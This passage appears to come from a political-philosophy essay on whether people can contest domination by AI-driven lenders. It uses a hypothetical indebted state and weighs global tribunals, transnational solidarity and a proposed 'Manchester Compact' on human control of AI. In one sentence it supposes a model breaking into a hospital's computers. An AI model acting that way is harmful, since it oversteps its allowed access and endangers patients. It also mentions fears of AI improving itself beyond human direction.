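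The objection may also be persuasive because people inside a structure seem unable to change it. Marin, in *Structural Responsibility*, attributes this impression to a habit of thinking of structures only as constraints, which implies that change has to come from outside them. She argues that actions get their social meaning from structures, through public interpretation, and that this is why actions can also transform those structures. For example, each lender charges Eastland more partly because it expects the others to. If a large pension fund announced that it saw no extra risk in worker directors and bought the bonds at 3 per cent, other lenders might start to interpret the law differently.

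Both replies show that a shared responsibility can require particular things of particular people, but neither gives Eastland any control. If the lenders relented out of conscience, they could change their minds the following year, so Eastland would be in much the same position as the slave with a kind owner. Young and Gädeke can explain who ought to help build protection for Eastland, but that protection requires institutions, because it has to hold whether or not the lenders feel responsible.

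### Three aims that conflict

According to *Republicanism and Global Institutions* (Ronzoni, 2017), republicans should want global institutions to avoid concentrating too much power, bring informal and unequal power under institutional control, and keep citizens active and vigilant. Ronzoni argues that these aims often conflict, and that together they don't settle whether the world should keep its separate states, move to a cosmopolitan order or try something else.

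Suppose governments set up a World Lending Board that can inspect lenders' AI systems and cap the interest a state pays after it passes a new law. The board would bring the lenders' informal power under control. But it could also refuse Eastland a cap, or offer one only if Eastland rewrote its pension law, which the separate lenders could never have demanded. Eastland would then have a body to take its complaints to, but that body might dominate it. Giving every state a vote on the board would make this less likely, but the board's decisions would then come from bargaining among nearly two hundred governments, which voters would find very hard to follow. A board that could only publish reports would not be able to dominate states, but the lenders could ignore it.

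A tribunal with one narrow power might do better. It could require lenders that use AI to give their reasons for marking a country down, and to reconsider if those reasons rested on a factual mistake. Suppose every lender had misread Eastland's law and the tribunal got them to correct the error after a year. Eastland would still pay the extra two points on the bonds it sold that year, which comes to 2 per cent of GDP over five years. Repealing the law after a year would have cost the same, but with the correction Eastland could keep the law. Keeping it without the correction would have cost 6 per cent.

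The tribunal would have no power over interest rates in general, so it could hardly dominate anyone, and citizens could follow a public hearing. It would not help Eastland if the lenders were right about the risk. It might also struggle with systems whose decisions nobody can explain, unless the lack of an explanation counted against the lenders.

Ronzoni thinks there may be a modest case for small changes of this kind, because governments can reverse them and they are less likely to have unexpected bad effects. Starting small seems sensible for lending, but it is riskier if Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, since people might lose the leverage to make further changes while still trying out the early ones.

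### Neighbours in an apartment building

Even a small tribunal needs the support of many governments. In her article on solidarity, published online in January 2026, Ronzoni asks why their citizens would bother. She wants institutions strong enough to protect every people from domination but not so strong that they take over the powers of states. She borrows the idea of a "demoicracy" from debates about the European Union. In a demoicracy, peoples govern some things together without becoming a single people.

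Solidarity, in Ronzoni's sense, holds among people who share a fate and act together to change it, like workers on strike. She thinks citizens of different countries can feel it while staying attached to their own countries. For example, nineteenth-century republicans in exile helped one another against Europe's monarchies, although most wanted separate republics at home. In a 2017 survey, EU citizens chose among four images of the Union, and more people chose an apartment building than a common home, a courtyard or a sinking ship. Neighbours in an apartment building have their own front doors but must fix the roof together. Ronzoni suggests that allied parties could campaign for the same measure, such as capital controls, in several countries at once. She observes that right-wing populists already coordinate across borders in this way.

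Something like this might work for Eastland. If ten indebted countries passed the same law in the same month, lenders that wanted to avoid all ten would have to lend a great deal of money elsewhere. But an eleventh country could stay out and borrow more cheaply, just as Northland gained by cutting its tax rate first. The nineteenth-century exiles also had kings to overthrow, and it is harder to rally people in ten countries against an interest rate. The survey is only mildly encouraging, because EU citizens already share a parliament and a court, and choosing an image requires no sacrifice. Ronzoni herself is only cautiously hopeful, and says we won't know unless we try.

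### The Manchester Compact

The British government is now trying to get a much larger group of states to agree on AI. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. Its core principle, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham fears that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that nobody can reliably prove current safety methods will work on more powerful systems.

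That danger is serious, but Eastland faces a different one. Its interest rate would still rise even if every lender kept complete control of its own AI system, because controlling each system separately doesn't give anyone control of what the systems do together.

Of the Compact's four "guardrails", independent checks on developers would do the most to give people someone to direct their objections to. If outside experts could demand changes to a model, its developer would have to answer them. But so far Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations. Companies can decline these checks, which therefore give nobody much control. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 in September without letting the institute test it first.

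Another guardrail would have developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. This gives people someone to complain to when a developer is behind the event, as when a model breaks into a hospital's computers. Eastland's higher interest rate wouldn't count as an incident, because each system would be working as its owner intended. Openness might still help a little, because if developers published how their models rate different kinds of law, Eastland could at least show that the lenders were all reacting to the same thing.

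The Compact also requires that AI "does what we want" and that "we" can step in when it goes wrong. This would keep a person answerable for each system, which matters if the alternative is a system that nobody can stop. But it doesn't say who "we" are, and the lenders could step in whenever they liked while Eastland couldn't.

The remaining guardrail, that AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors, gives people no one to address their complaints to. It could also strengthen a dominator, since somebody has to decide who the bad actors are. In June 2026 the American government cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's Fable 5 on security grounds, under an order it had not published.

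Burnham said in September that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, 2026). This would give voters someone to hold responsible, but mainly in the countries that take the decisions. The Cabinet committee on AI that Burnham will chair, for example, answers to Britain's parliament. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Other governments can argue with a draft, but most of the world's states have no seat of their own in the G20. Britain has also offered to share the institute's expertise with other countries, though it could withdraw the offer. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces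 a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight. Until then, British citizens will have no such law to invoke against a developer.

The announcement includes no process for hearing complaints from countries harmed by AI systems. The G20 could add one without creating a world authority. National tax offices enforce the global minimum tax, and national regulators could likewise agree to hear foreign complaints about developers and lenders in their own countries and to publish reasoned answers by a deadline. Eastland could then complain to the regulator in each country whose lenders had marked it down. Each regulator would be judging its own country's companies, so Eastland would also need a right of appeal, perhaps to a panel that borrowing states help appoint. The United States would have to take part, since its companies own most of the world's AI computing power,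 but it has already won an exemption from part of the minimum tax.
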